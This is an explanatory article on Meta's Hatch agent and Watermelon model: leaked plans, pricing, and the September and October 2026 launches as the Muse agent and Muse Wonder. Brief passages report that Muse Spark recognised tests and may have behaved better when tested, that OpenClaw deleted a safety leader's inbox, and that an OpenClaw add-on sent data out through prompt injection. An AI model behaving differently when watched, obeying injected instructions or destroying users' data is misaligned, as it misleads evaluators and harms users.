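# Meta's Watermelon model and Hatch agent: the August 2026 launch plans and what followed

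## Meta's AI models and agents before August 2026

Watermelon was an AI model and Hatch was an AI agent, both made by Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta released Hatch as the Muse agent on September 8 and Watermelon as Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on October 12, each within the window that The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported in August 2026.

### Models, agents and their names

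An AI model is a trained system that turns an input, such as text or an image, into an output. An AI agent is software that uses a model to carry out a task in steps, with tools such as a web browser or an email account. For example, someone who asks a model for a restaurant table for four on Friday evening gets back text with some suggestions, and perhaps a message to send to the restaurant, but still has to make the booking.

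An agent passes the same request to a model, along with a list of the tools the agent can operate. The model's output is now an instruction, such as to open the restaurant's booking page. The agent software opens the page and feeds its contents back to the model, whose next output might be to choose the 7:30 slot. This exchange continues until the software has entered the name and phone number and pressed the confirmation button. The Rundown's *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition* lists table bookings among the jobs people might hand to the Muse agent, which can navigate websites, fill out forms and carry on after the user closes the app. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), it does this work on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud. The user's own phone or laptop can therefore be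 off.

The model and the software around it can change separately. A developer can put a better model into an existing agent, and one model can serve several products. For example, the Muse Spark model series powered the Muse agent at launch and had been running Meta AI, the company's general chat assistant, since April. Either part can also cause an agent to fail. An agent may botch a booking because the model misread the page, or because the surrounding software didn't require the user's approval before paying.

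Companies give unreleased products internal names partly for convenience, since engineers need something to call a project long before anyone settles on a brand. Secrecy is the other reason. The word "Watermelon" in a leaked calendar tells an outsider very little. These are the three internal names that matter here:

| Internal name | What it was | Name at release | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
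| Avocado | AI model | Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 |
| Hatch | AI agent | Muse agent | September 8, 2026 |
| Watermelon | AI model | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | October 12, 2026 |

The evidence for the first row is weak. FlowVideo's *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins*, a vendor's blog post, links Avocado to Muse Spark. Meta's public names are, if anything, more confusing than its internal ones, because the company uses "Muse" for a family of models, a coding agent (Muse Code) and the consumer agent.

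### From Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Meta announced the first model in its Llama series, which preceded Muse, in February 2023. It planned to share the model with academic researchers case by case, but a copy leaked about a week later. Siegler (2026) argues in *Meta's Complicated AI Context* that Meta made openness its strategy only after this leak. Meta published Llama 2's weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) so that anyone could download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Llama 3 was even more successful.

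Critics widely panned Llama 4, released in April 2025, as a dud, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). A row over its benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, made things worse. Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions of the model to raise its published scores, while the version most people could use did less well. Critics also made the more serious charge that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test answers, which a Meta AI executive flatly denied at the time, according to *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026). Meta's admission alone justifies some caution about any chart it publishes alongside a new model.

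Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's cofounder and chief executive, responded by bringing in new leadership and researchers. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, a startup that supplies data for training AI, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's first chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, named after the field's term for AI that exceeds human ability. He and Zuckerberg then recruited researchers from rival laboratories with pay packages that reportedly ran into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

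The rebuilding ran into problems. In March 2026 Meta set up a separate applied AI engineering group under Maher Saba, who reports to the chief technology officer rather than Wang. Kahn writes that many observers saw this as Zuckerberg hedging his bets. Weiss describes staff who felt whiplashed by the changes, and engineers in the applied group doing data collection work that some considered mind-numbing.

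Muse Spark, released on April 8, 2026, was the new division's first model and Meta's first reasoning model, one that works through a problem in steps before answering. In its most demanding mode, it could start several subagents to work on parts of a question in parallel. Meta said it had rebuilt its training methods over nine months and could now match Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the computing power.

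This time Meta did not release the model's weights. People could use Muse Spark for free in the Meta AI app and on the web, but outside developers got only a private preview for selected partners. Kahn points out that this was more restrictive than the paid services of Meta's rivals. *Life After Llama* describes the change as a significant loss for the many developers who had built projects on Llama.

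Muse Spark put Meta back among the leading AI laboratories. It ranked fourth in April on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Meta said the model was weaker at coding and at "long-horizon agentic systems", tasks in which a model has to keep acting sensibly over many steps. A consumer agent depends most on these abilities. Meta described Muse Spark as deliberately small and fast, the first model in a "scaling ladder" in which each model would test the methods for a larger successor.

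In safety testing for that launch, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. This is a problem for testers because a model that can spot a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Meta's follow-up found early evidence of such an effect on a small subset of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Meta decided this was not a reason to hold back the release.

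### The releases of summer 2026

Meta then released new models quickly, and the first two updates targeted the weaknesses it had admitted in April.

- July 9: Muse Spark 1.1, an update for agent work, with gains in coding and in operating a computer. Meta opened it to outside developers in a public preview.
- August 5: Muse Spark 1.2, an update for coding, together with Muse Code, Meta's coding agent.
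- August 10: Muse Glimmer, a group of smaller models with open weights, designed to run on a laptop.

The July update was Meta's biggest step toward a consumer agent. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) describes a model that can plan a job, hand parts of it to subagents and keep track of up to a million tokens of material (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). It can click through a program as a person would, or write a short script when that is faster. In one of Meta's demonstrations, the model took a smartphone video of an object for sale, extracted usable photos from it and operated the user's browser to create a listing on Facebook Marketplace. This covers most of what a personal agent does, but a demonstration chosen by Meta doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Weiss noted that Meta had compared the model with older OpenAI and Anthropic products and left out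 their newest ones, which were still ahead on at least one coding leaderboard.

Meta said it "co-trained" Muse Spark 1.2 and its agent, Muse Code, so that the model would perform best inside Muse Code (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). The training included examples of the model using Muse Code's own tools. Developers paid $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, but Willison also noted an unusual discount of more than 90%, to $0.10 and $0.20, for those who let Meta use their data to improve its products.

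Muse Glimmer partly reversed the closed policy of April. Developers could again download a Meta model, modify it and run it on their own hardware, and Meta promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the following weeks, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Meta released a newer model, Muse Spark 1.3, on September 2, six days before the Muse agent.

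### OpenClaw and the room it left

The press usually compared Hatch with OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal agent. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it under another name in November 2025. By early March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough measure of interest among programmers. OpenClaw runs on the user's own hardware and can read and write files, send messages, browse the web and run scripts. TechRadar's *What is OpenClaw?* contrasts this with a chatbot, which stops once it has produced a response. Users instruct OpenClaw through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram.

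*Agents Unleashed* explains that OpenClaw has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or another developer. The agent is free, but whoever hosts the model may charge for every token. Programmers like this freedom, but for everyone else it meant installing the software, getting an access key from a model company, watching a metered bill and deciding which accounts to open to a program that acts by itself. IBTimes UK's *AI Agents Are Autonomously Building Their Own Social Network* reported a warning from Shadow, one of the project's maintainers, that OpenClaw was far too dangerous for anyone who could not understand how to run a command line, the text window for typing instructions to a computer.

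An agent with access to email and files is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Cisco's security researchers tested one third-party add-on for OpenClaw and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge.

OpenClaw's developers agreed that setup was a problem, and wrote when they released version 2.0 on August 30 that installation was "the first place we needed to make OpenClaw easier". InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that the new version looks for resources already on the user's computer and starts from those. By then Siegler was asking whether Hatch would be the "OpenClaw for Normies" he had been waiting for. He was sceptical because he thought Meta had lately struggled to build products that people wanted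 when it could not buy them. Meta had made a deal to buy the agent startup Manus, but China blocked it. Siegler wondered whether Meta had held Manus long enough to copy its technology, though he offered no evidence that it had.

Meta succeeded at least in making its Muse agent easy to use. After a few days of testing, Bell (2026) reported "very little learning curve" in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*. OpenClaw apparently inspired much of the agent's design. Meta's Nat Friedman acknowledged this, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), but that is an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder and so weak evidence. Because Muse runs in Meta's cloud, users don't have to install it, but they must trust Meta with whatever they connect to it. Running in the cloud also does not by itself reduce the risk of prompt injection, because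 the agent still reads web pages written by strangers.

### Zuckerberg's essay on personal superintelligence

Zuckerberg set out the idea of AI that serves individuals in Meta's July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*. He returned to it in Meta's 6,500-word *The Future is for Everyone* on August 10, 2026, the day of the Muse Glimmer release. He wrote that everyone would have a personal agent working around the clock on their health, career, finances and household. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people, and those who wanted more computing would pay for it through a "dynamic auction mechanism". Zuckerberg said this would get everyone the lowest possible price. But an auction also gives scarce computing to whoever will pay the most, so access for everyone else depends largely on how much the free version includes, and he gave no figure for that.

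He also presented wide distribution as a safety measure. He argued that the main danger is one company, one government or an AI itself gaining too much power, and that the remedy is to give everybody capable agents that check one another. He added that people will not hand sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, so if billions of people come to use and scrutinise them, the problem of aligning agents with their users' interests will have been solved. That conclusion is doubtful, because people can come to rely on a product whose failures are rare or hard to see, and its popularity would not reveal them. More concretely, he committed to giving Meta's independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them.

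Fortune (2026) reported that critics derided the essay as fantastical. Zuckerberg wrote that personal agents should have a fully private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information. But Axios pointed out that Meta AI's policies at the time let the company train on nearly every interaction, except those in a recently added incognito mode. The essay does not mention Hatch or Watermelon by name, and it gives no date for the agent it describes.

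## What internal documents and remarks said before the launches

Reporters had been writing about Hatch for three months by the time Zuckerberg published his August essay, relying almost entirely on leaked documents and unnamed sources. Channel Insider's *Meta Readies Hatch AI Agent With a Possible $200 Premium Tier* (2026) reported that, as of August 25, Meta had not publicly confirmed the product, its launch date or its price. Jyoti Mann of The Information broke most of the news, in reports on May 5, June 3 and August 24. Business Insider also obtained leaks of Wang's remarks to staff in July and a memo about Hatch in August.

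### May: an agent developed with a rival's models

Mann's first report, *Meta Is Building an AI Agent Called ‘Hatch’*, relied on unnamed "people familiar with the efforts". The Information reported that Meta was building a consumer version of OpenClaw and might change the name Hatch before launch. One source said Meta wanted to start internal testing by the end of June. According to Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called ‘Hatch’*, Meta was building its own agent partly because OpenClaw is "far too complicated for most non-technical users". OpenClaw had also deleted the inbox of one of Meta's safety leaders.

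The same source said that, to train the agent, Meta engineers had built "sandboxed" imitations of real websites, including DoorDash (food delivery), Etsy (handmade goods), Reddit, Yelp and Outlook. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which mistakes have no outside effect. If the agent orders the wrong meal on the simulated DoorDash, no restaurant receives the order, and the engineers can reset the site and run the task again. But real websites change their layouts, show pop-ups and block automated visitors, so an agent that does well in the sandbox may still fail on the real sites.

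Meta was developing Hatch with two models from Anthropic, a direct competitor. Digital Today, relaying Mann's report, named them as Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and wrote that Meta expected to switch to Muse Spark at launch. It said Hatch was being trained "on" the Claude models, which is ambiguous. The Next Web's *Meta plans to launch its OpenClaw rival within weeks* (2026) is clearer, reporting that the agent was running on Claude during development. This is a sensible approach, because engineers can work on the browser controls, the memory and the approval steps with a strong model from another company and put in their own model later. They then have to test everything again, because the new model may misread pages that the old one handled well.

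Meta also had a reason to use other companies' models, since Muse Spark was weak at long tasks, as Meta had admitted in April. Digital Today reported that Meta was trying to make Hatch better at judging when to act without instructions, handling more information at once, and remembering details across conversations, which fits that admission. In July, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told Big Technology that Meta was renting models from some of its competitors as it worked toward "personal superintelligence". His statement makes the Claude report more believable but doesn't confirm which models Hatch used.

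Two days after Mann's report, TestingCatalog's *Meta prepares Hatch Agent under waitlist and social media skills* (2026) described traces of Hatch in the code of Meta's products. These suggested that Meta would put the agent behind a waitlist and that it would generate images and video. Other people can check code, but they can't check an anonymous source. Developers often write code for features that never ship, though, so the traces showed that work was under way but little about what Meta would release.

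### June: a price of up to $199.99 a month

Mann's June 3 report in The Information, *Meta Looks to Charge Up to $200 a Month*, drew on internal documents. It said that Meta was "considering" this price and that Hatch "could" launch with several tiers, the most expensive at $199.99. The documents are better evidence of what Meta had written down than the recollections behind the May report, but they still show only a price under discussion.

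In its plans, Meta called the premium tier Hatch Plus, according to the news site RuntimeWire, as relayed by The Next Web. Subscribers would get five to ten times the daily capacity of the free version. Hatch Plus would have cost 25 times the $7.99 a month Meta was then charging for access to its chatbot.

An agent costs more to run than a chatbot because a single task can take dozens of calls to the model. The Next Web mentions that Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, ran up a $1.3 million bill in one month by using agents at scale. The obvious responses are to limit free use and charge for heavy use, an arrangement Zuckerberg's essay later described in general terms.

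It seems more likely that Meta based the $199.99 price on what its rivals charged than on cost alone. Mann noted that the price would match the top tiers of established AI companies. If $199.99 buys five to ten times the free allowance, each free allowance would be worth $20 to $40 a month at that price. A billion free users at $20 a month would come to $60 billion a quarter, about as much as Meta's revenue of $60.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Meta could hardly have planned to serve billions of free users if it expected them to cost that much.

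Jeremiah Dillon, who works in product marketing at the software company Confluent, wrote on X that the market for a consumer OpenClaw at $199.99 a month was exactly zero. He suggested that the number might instead be Meta's average bill per user for Anthropic's Opus model, but that doesn't fit Mann's report, which describes it as the price of a premium subscription.

A sardonic post on TokenFeed claimed that Meta was planning a broader US launch of Hatch in July, which would make the September launch at least a month late. The July date deserves little weight, because the same post calls OpenClaw "Meta's open-source tool", which it never was.

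### July: Wang's comparison of Watermelon with GPT-5.5

The first substantial leak about Watermelon came on July 2, when Business Insider, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported what Wang had told employees at an internal town hall. *Meta AI chief says ‘Watermelon’ model has caught up to GPT-5.5* (Sunil, 2026) relays the report. Wang said Watermelon was "currently in training" and had caught up with GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's flagship model. He added that it "uses an order of magnitude more compute than Avocado". Sunil identifies Avocado as Muse Spark, which supports a link that previously rested on a vendor's blog post.

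Compute here means the total amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, though people use the phrase loosely and Wang may have meant eight or fifteen. Researchers often estimate training compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly its weights. A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer could reach ten times that figure by training the same model on ten times as much text, or by making both the model and the amount of text about 3.2 times larger, since 3.2 × 3.2 is roughly ten. Wang's remark doesn't show which of these Meta did, or how much of the compute went into later stages of training, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted based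 on the results.

A model's errors in predicting text tend to fall slowly as compute grows, and each further improvement takes much more compute than the last, so ten times the compute does not make a model ten times better. Training methods matter as well. Meta had said in April that Muse Spark could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, so better methods had already helped Meta about as much as the increase in compute Wang was now describing.

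Wang's claim about compute deserves more trust than the claim about having "caught up." A company knows how many chips it has used and for how long, so the head of its AI division should get the compute roughly right. "Caught up" depends on which tests Meta ran and how it ran them, and Sunil's account includes no scores. The model was also unfinished. More training could improve it, but Meta still had to turn it into a product, and that work, which includes safety testing, can change how a model performs.

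Wang had a stake in the comparison too, because he was responsible for the model and was addressing a workforce that had just been through layoffs. Zuckerberg admitted that the layoffs had not been as "clean" as they should have been. He was more cautious than Wang at the same meeting, according to a Reuters report that Sunil cites.

Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23. That was ten weeks before Wang's remarks became public. A week before they did, Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO* that OpenAI was releasing the model's successor in stages, starting with a limited group. So even if Wang was right that Watermelon had matched GPT-5.5, OpenAI had already begun releasing a newer model, and Meta was still months from releasing Watermelon.

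Wang also promised on X that day that a Muse Spark update would arrive soon and narrow the gap in coding. That update was Muse Spark 1.1, a separate model from Watermelon.

### August 24: the dates for Hatch and Watermelon

Meta planned to launch Hatch "as soon as the next several weeks" and was "targeting October" for Watermelon, according to internal documents cited in the free opening of Mann's third report, The Information's *Meta Plans to Launch ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Platform in Coming Weeks*. The opening also links Hatch to Zuckerberg's hopes of making money from AI. Advertising still supplied about 98% of Meta's revenue, and the company expected capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026.

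The rest of the article is behind a paywall, but other outlets relayed its contents. The Next Web took several details from RuntimeWire's account. ClawBeat's *Meta's paid AI agent Hatch launches soon* (2026) is a machine-written summary of an article in The Decoder, a German AI news site. These accounts largely agree, but this shouldn't count as confirmation because all of them go back to Mann.

According to these accounts, Meta had trained Hatch to use DoorDash, Etsy, Reddit, Yelp and Outlook. Early prototypes had a dashboard for tools that the agent built for its user, such as a fitness tracker or a travel itinerary. Meta had not settled the price, and $199.99 was still the highest figure under consideration. It was also building a way for people to connect other companies' agents to WhatsApp and talk to them there, and a limited rollout could begin that week. This would give Meta a role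 even if people preferred another company's agent to Hatch.

The reporters learned much less about Watermelon. They could not establish whether Meta would release it as part of the Muse family or under a separate name. The Next Web also listed the model that would power Hatch as something to watch, so Mann's report had evidently not settled whether Hatch would run on Watermelon.

A planning document is good evidence of what a company intended at the time, but it doesn't show how confident the planners were or whether the date later changed. Mann's wording allowed for this, since "as soon as" gives only the earliest likely date. Some of the outlets that repeated the story were less careful. The News International's *Meta’s new Hatch AI agent* (2026), for example, said Meta was "set to launch" the agent.

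| Outlet | Date | Wording about Hatch |
|---|---|---|
| The Information | August 24 | plans to launch "as soon as the next several weeks" |
| Channel Insider | August 25 | "as soon as late August or early September" |
| The News International | August 25 | "set to launch", "as early as September" |
| ClawBeat | August 25 | "set to launch", "in the coming weeks" |
| The Next Web | August 26 | "will launch a consumer AI agent within weeks" |

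Watermelon's date likewise came to be stated with more certainty, as Mann's "targeting October" became "scheduled for October" in ClawBeat. Meta met both dates, but readers in August had no reason to treat them as promises.

Later reports changed the price more than the dates. ClawBeat's headline calls Hatch a "paid AI agent", although the plans included a free version. The Next Web writes that Meta had decided users would pay for the computing, but the same article says final pricing was not set. The websites listed in May were simulated sites for training, which doesn't require Meta to have any arrangement with the real companies, such as Etsy. ClawBeat presents them as services that Hatch was designed to integrate with.

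### The staff memo and the last days before launch

On August 27 Hugh Langley of Business Insider reported on an internal memo that explained Hatch to Meta's employees. *Meta is testing Hatch with employees* (Drecksler, 2026) summarises the memo's main points. According to the memo, the agent has its own computer and can fill in forms, buy things and carry out long research tasks. It connects to email, calendars, Spotify, Instagram and the restaurant booking service OpenTable. It keeps working after the user closes the app and asks for approval before doing anything sensitive. Users name their agent, choose how it talks and decide what it should pay attention to. Meta also claimed that Hatch remembers more than rival products.

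The Next Web pointed out that these services differ from the ones in the August 24 coverage, and that Meta had confirmed neither list. The lists may differ because DoorDash, Etsy and the others were sites that Meta had simulated for training, according to the May report, while the memo covers the accounts that employees could connect.

The manager who circulated the memo had an agent called Veda, which had found a dog sitter, bought a Father's Day present and fixed the manager's sleep. Father's Day fell on June 21 in 2026, so unless the gift was late, at least one employee had a working version of Hatch by then. That fits Mann's report in May that the goal was internal testing by the end of June. Meta opened the test to employees outside its AI lab in July, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Meta Trials Consumer AI Agent for Everyday Online Tasks*.

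The memo is stronger evidence about Hatch's features than any of the planning documents, because its readers could open the agent and check whether it had them. It is weaker evidence of how well they worked, because its author wanted colleagues to try the product and picked errands that had gone well. The rule that the agent asks before sensitive steps depends on the software recognising which steps are sensitive, and an anecdote about a dog sitter can't show how often it does.

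Meta kept encouraging employees to use Hatch until shortly before the launch. Pearl (2026), in *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*, relays a WIRED report that the company was pushing the agent on staff while easing off "tokenmaxxing", the practice of using as much AI as possible at work. Pearl found the combination odd, since such an agent uses many tokens. But employees who ran their own errands through Hatch could find faults before the public did. The Information's *Inside Meta's Efforts* described an extensive effort during the same period to make the agent safe.

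Wang came close to publicly confirming the plan on September 2, when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3. He told Axios in an interview that the model's usability improvements would help with "personal agents that can work 24/7 on your behalf" (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026).

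## Whether the two launch dates held

Meta launched its agent on Tuesday, September 8, six days after that interview. Meta (2026) introduced it as Muse, "a secure, private personal AI agent", and did not mention the name Hatch. Neither did the Associated Press report that day, which ABC News published as *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). The link between the two names comes from a Reuters story, published by Deccan Chronicle as *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026), which described the agent as "known internally as Hatch". The features also match, since both the Muse agent and the agent in the August staff memo have their own computer, keep working after the user closes the app and ask before they send an email or buy something.

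Watermelon followed on Monday, October 12, as two models named Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) called them the company's "most capable models to date", a description Meta had given Muse Spark less than five weeks earlier. The Axios report *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) described them as "previously known by the code-name Watermelon".

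| Internal name | Target reported on August 24 | Actual date | Days after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatch | "as soon as the next several weeks" | September 8 | 15 |
| Watermelon | October | October 12 | 49 |

Meta met both launch targets, but the Hatch target was much harder to miss. It had no latest date, so Meta could have launched Hatch in November without clearly breaking the plan. The Watermelon target ran only to the end of October, and Meta met it with 19 days to spare.

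A product can launch on time without being ready. Reuters reported that Meta released the agent despite internal concerns about how it handled access to sensitive personal data.

### Who could use the Muse agent, and at what price

At launch the Muse agent was open only to people in the United States aged 18 or over. They could use it on iOS, Android or muse.ai, and talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, told readers to sign up at the website. In May, code in Meta's products had pointed to a waitlist. "Sign up" could mean joining a queue or just creating an account, and Meta's phrase "rolling out" fits either. ClawBeat's figure of 500,000 users in a week suggests that any queue moved quickly, but the figure comes from an AI-written summary, which is weak evidence.

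Several features Meta announced that day were not yet available. Support for its AI glasses, payment through Shop Pay and logins through the password manager 1Password were "coming soon". The most important missing feature was Muse Confidential VM, a version of the agent's virtual machine encrypted with a key that only the user holds. Zuckerberg had called for such a private mode in August, but at launch Meta promised it for later in the year.

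Meta said it did not share conversations with its advertising systems, but Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, pointed out that this was "a policy rather than a property of the system", so users had to rely on Meta's promise. According to Axios, Meta could also use people's queries unless they opted out.

Meta's top price for the agent was $100 a month, about half the $199.99 it had been considering in the leaked documents. The agent had a free version and two paid plans, which TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists as Power, at $20 a month, and Maximum, at $100. Meta therefore did not test Jeremiah Dillon's view that nobody would pay $199.99.

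It is less clear whether the agent itself became cheaper. Under the leaked plans, Hatch Plus subscribers would have had five to ten times the free version's daily capacity. In its launch announcement, Meta offered subscriptions "for people who want to do more" but did not say how much more. If the $100 plan covers half the work Hatch Plus would have covered, each task costs a subscriber the same as it would have under Hatch Plus. Meta may have dropped an expensive tier, cut the price of the same tier, or split one tier into two.

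Wang told Axios that the "vast majority" of users should be able to do what they need with the free version, and that subscriptions would help cover the heaviest users' computing costs. The agent had no ads. Meta was looking at ways to earn money from commerce instead. That would make sense for an agent that shops, but it would also give Meta a financial interest in what the agent buys.

### Who could use Muse Wonder

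The October release was mainly for programmers. Fried reported that Meta offered Muse Wonder through its coding agent, Muse Code, and through the Meta Model API, which lets a developer's own software send requests to the model. Only Muse Code subscribers could use the more capable Muse Wonder Full. The Muse agent still used Muse Spark that Monday. Meta said that Muse Wonder would come to the agent later, beginning with paying subscribers.

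Muse Code probably had few users at that point, so the model that Meta considered its best seems to have reached a small audience. Amplifying's *Muse Code*, a profile on a site that tracks coding agents, lists it as a beta product. Amplifying found 568 pieces of public work on GitHub attributed to Muse Code as of October 12 and ranked it 25th among 40 command-line agents. Actual use must be higher, because companies mostly keep their code private.

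The price of access is less clear than it was for the Muse agent. Fried gives no price for either model. Amplifying lists no single entry price for Muse Code, since people could subscribe at prices that varied by region or pay for tokens through the API. The price Meta charged developers for Muse Spark 1.2 in August may be a poor guide to Muse Wonder's, because AI companies often use extra compute to train a larger model, and larger models cost more to run.

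Developers could not download the new models and run them on their own machines, and Meta would not say whether it would ever release the weights. Wang said the company was "still committed to open source" and pointed to Muse Glimmer, the group of small models from August, and to technology that lets people put their Muse agent on hardware. Meta planned to publish a model card with only some safety details on launch day and a fuller report afterwards.

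### The WhatsApp platform for outside agents

The August reports also gave a date for a third plan. A limited rollout of WhatsApp's connection to other companies' agents could begin in the week of August 24 to 30.

Four days later, on September 3, WABetaInfo, a site that follows test versions of WhatsApp, revealed the feature in *WhatsApp is rolling out chats with third-party agents* (2026). It had found the feature in a beta for Android. The user gives the agent a name and a photo in WhatsApp's settings. WhatsApp then generates an API key, a long password for software, which the user copies into the service that hosts the agent. The agent then appears in the chat list like any other contact. An account can have up to five agents, and each can read only what the user sends it in its own chat.

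This evidence doesn't show whether Meta started on time. WABetaInfo reports features once it or its readers notice them, so September 3 is the latest date the rollout could have begun. Meta might have switched the feature on for a few accounts the week before without anyone writing about it, or it might have started a few days late. The plan was only that the rollout "could" begin that week, so such a short delay would hardly count as a broken promise.

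The platform had not opened to the public. In early September, only a very limited number of people in select countries had access. An iPhone version reached some testers on September 22, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats with third-party agents on iOS* (2026), which said wide availability might take some months. WhatsApp had given no date for it. Meta acknowledged the feature on a WhatsApp Help Center page, which iGeeksBlog's *WhatsApp may let users connect up to five third-party AI agents* cites. According to the page, these chats are not end-to-end encrypted, because a Meta service passes the messages to the agent's developer.

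Meta banned rival general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses in October 2025 and later let them back in for a fee. In June 2026 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, ordered Meta to restore free access, according to The News International's *WhatsApp beta to let you add up to 5 AI agents* (2026). Meta is appealing. The article's subheading puts the beta "days after" the order, but its text dates the order to June, more than two months before the beta. Meta may have had the Commission in mind when it built the feature, but the timing is poor evidence of that. The order also covers companies that offer an assistant to the public through a business account, while the beta lets one person connect their own agent.

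The delay mattered more to Meta's competitors than to Meta. From September 8, adults in the United States could message the Muse agent in WhatsApp, while other companies' agents were available there only to a few testers.

### Why two kept dates say little about longer plans

The September and October launches are weak evidence that Meta plans its AI releases well, because The Information reported the targets two weeks before one launch and seven weeks before the other, when most of the work was already done. Employees were using Hatch to run errands by June, and Watermelon was in training by the start of July. At that stage a company knows roughly what work remains, and only a late surprise, such as a serious bug or a bad result in safety testing, can delay a launch.

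Keeping two dates set shortly before launch is weak evidence of good long-range planning, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company with excellent long-range planning keeps 95% of the dates it sets within two months of a launch, and one with terrible long-range planning keeps 85%, because even a badly run project is predictable near its end. If the two launches are independent, the first company will keep both dates about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and the second about 72% (0.85 × 0.85). Someone who started out thinking Meta was equally likely to be either kind of company should, after seeing both dates kept, put the chance that it is the excellent planner at only about 56%.

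Another weakness of the leaked plans as evidence is that they show the dates Meta was working to in August, which may not have been its original targets. If Meta had first planned to launch Hatch in June, then moved it to July and then to September, the documents could look the same. A better test would compare the launches with much earlier targets.

The one fairly solid early target for Hatch, reported in May, was internal testing by the end of June, and Meta seems to have met it. But this was another short-range target, only about eight weeks ahead, and it was for an internal test. If TokenFeed's unreliable claim of a broader US launch in July were correct, the actual launch would be at least 39 days late.

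The May reports also described a longer-range plan to switch Hatch from Anthropic's Claude models to Muse Spark by launch. Meta kept to that plan, and four months later Muse Spark powered the Muse agent. This is modest evidence that Meta can carry out a plan over four months, but the plan concerned which model to use, so Meta could have kept to it however late the agent was.

Avocado, the model before Watermelon, is harder to judge. Meta released it as Muse Spark on April 8, as Kahn reported that day. Development took nine months, according to WaveSpeed, another vendor's blog that links the two names. That would put the start in early July 2025, just after Wang arrived, so Meta's new division seems to have started on the model almost at once. Only a target set well before April could show whether Avocado was late, because nine months may have been more or less time than Meta planned.

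Muse Confidential VM, a more private version of the agent, will be a better test of whether Meta meets its launch dates than either launch. Meta said publicly on September 8 that it aimed to release it before the end of the year, so nobody has to reconstruct the target from leaks. That gave Meta up to 114 days, more than twice the notice in the Watermelon report.

### If "launch" means access for everyone

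So far "launch" has meant the first day on which people outside Meta could use a product. That is the ordinary meaning, and the fairest one to apply to the August documents, since the reported targets did not mention worldwide availability. Technology companies often release products in stages. OpenAI had done so in June with GPT-5.6. Under stricter meanings of the word, the result changes:

| Meaning of "launch" | Hatch on September 8 | Watermelon on October 12 |
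|---|---|---|
| Some people outside Meta can use it | Yes | Yes |
| US adults can use it in a consumer app | Yes, after signing up | No |
| Everyone who uses Meta's services can use it | No | No |

The second meaning matters most for Watermelon. Mann's report described Hatch as a consumer product, and consumers did get it. The report described Watermelon only as Meta's latest AI model, so a release to developers met the target as worded, even though Meta's apps did not get a new model in October.

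The third meaning is too strict for judging a leaked schedule, but it fits Zuckerberg's ambitions. Meta wrote that it had built the Muse agent "for billions of people worldwide". The United States has fewer than 350 million people, so even if every American adult had signed up on the first day, the agent would have reached only a small fraction of those billions. Watermelon may never reach billions of people under its own name. Fried reported that Meta intends to build future specialised models for broader use across its products, which suggests that most people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp will get a successor to Muse Wonder instead.

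## What Watermelon was and how the Hatch agent came to use it

The Muse agent ran on Muse Spark when it launched, a month before Watermelon came out. The clearest link between the agent and Watermelon dates from November 6, when Meta gave the agent specialised models it had trained with Muse Wonder, rather than Muse Wonder itself.

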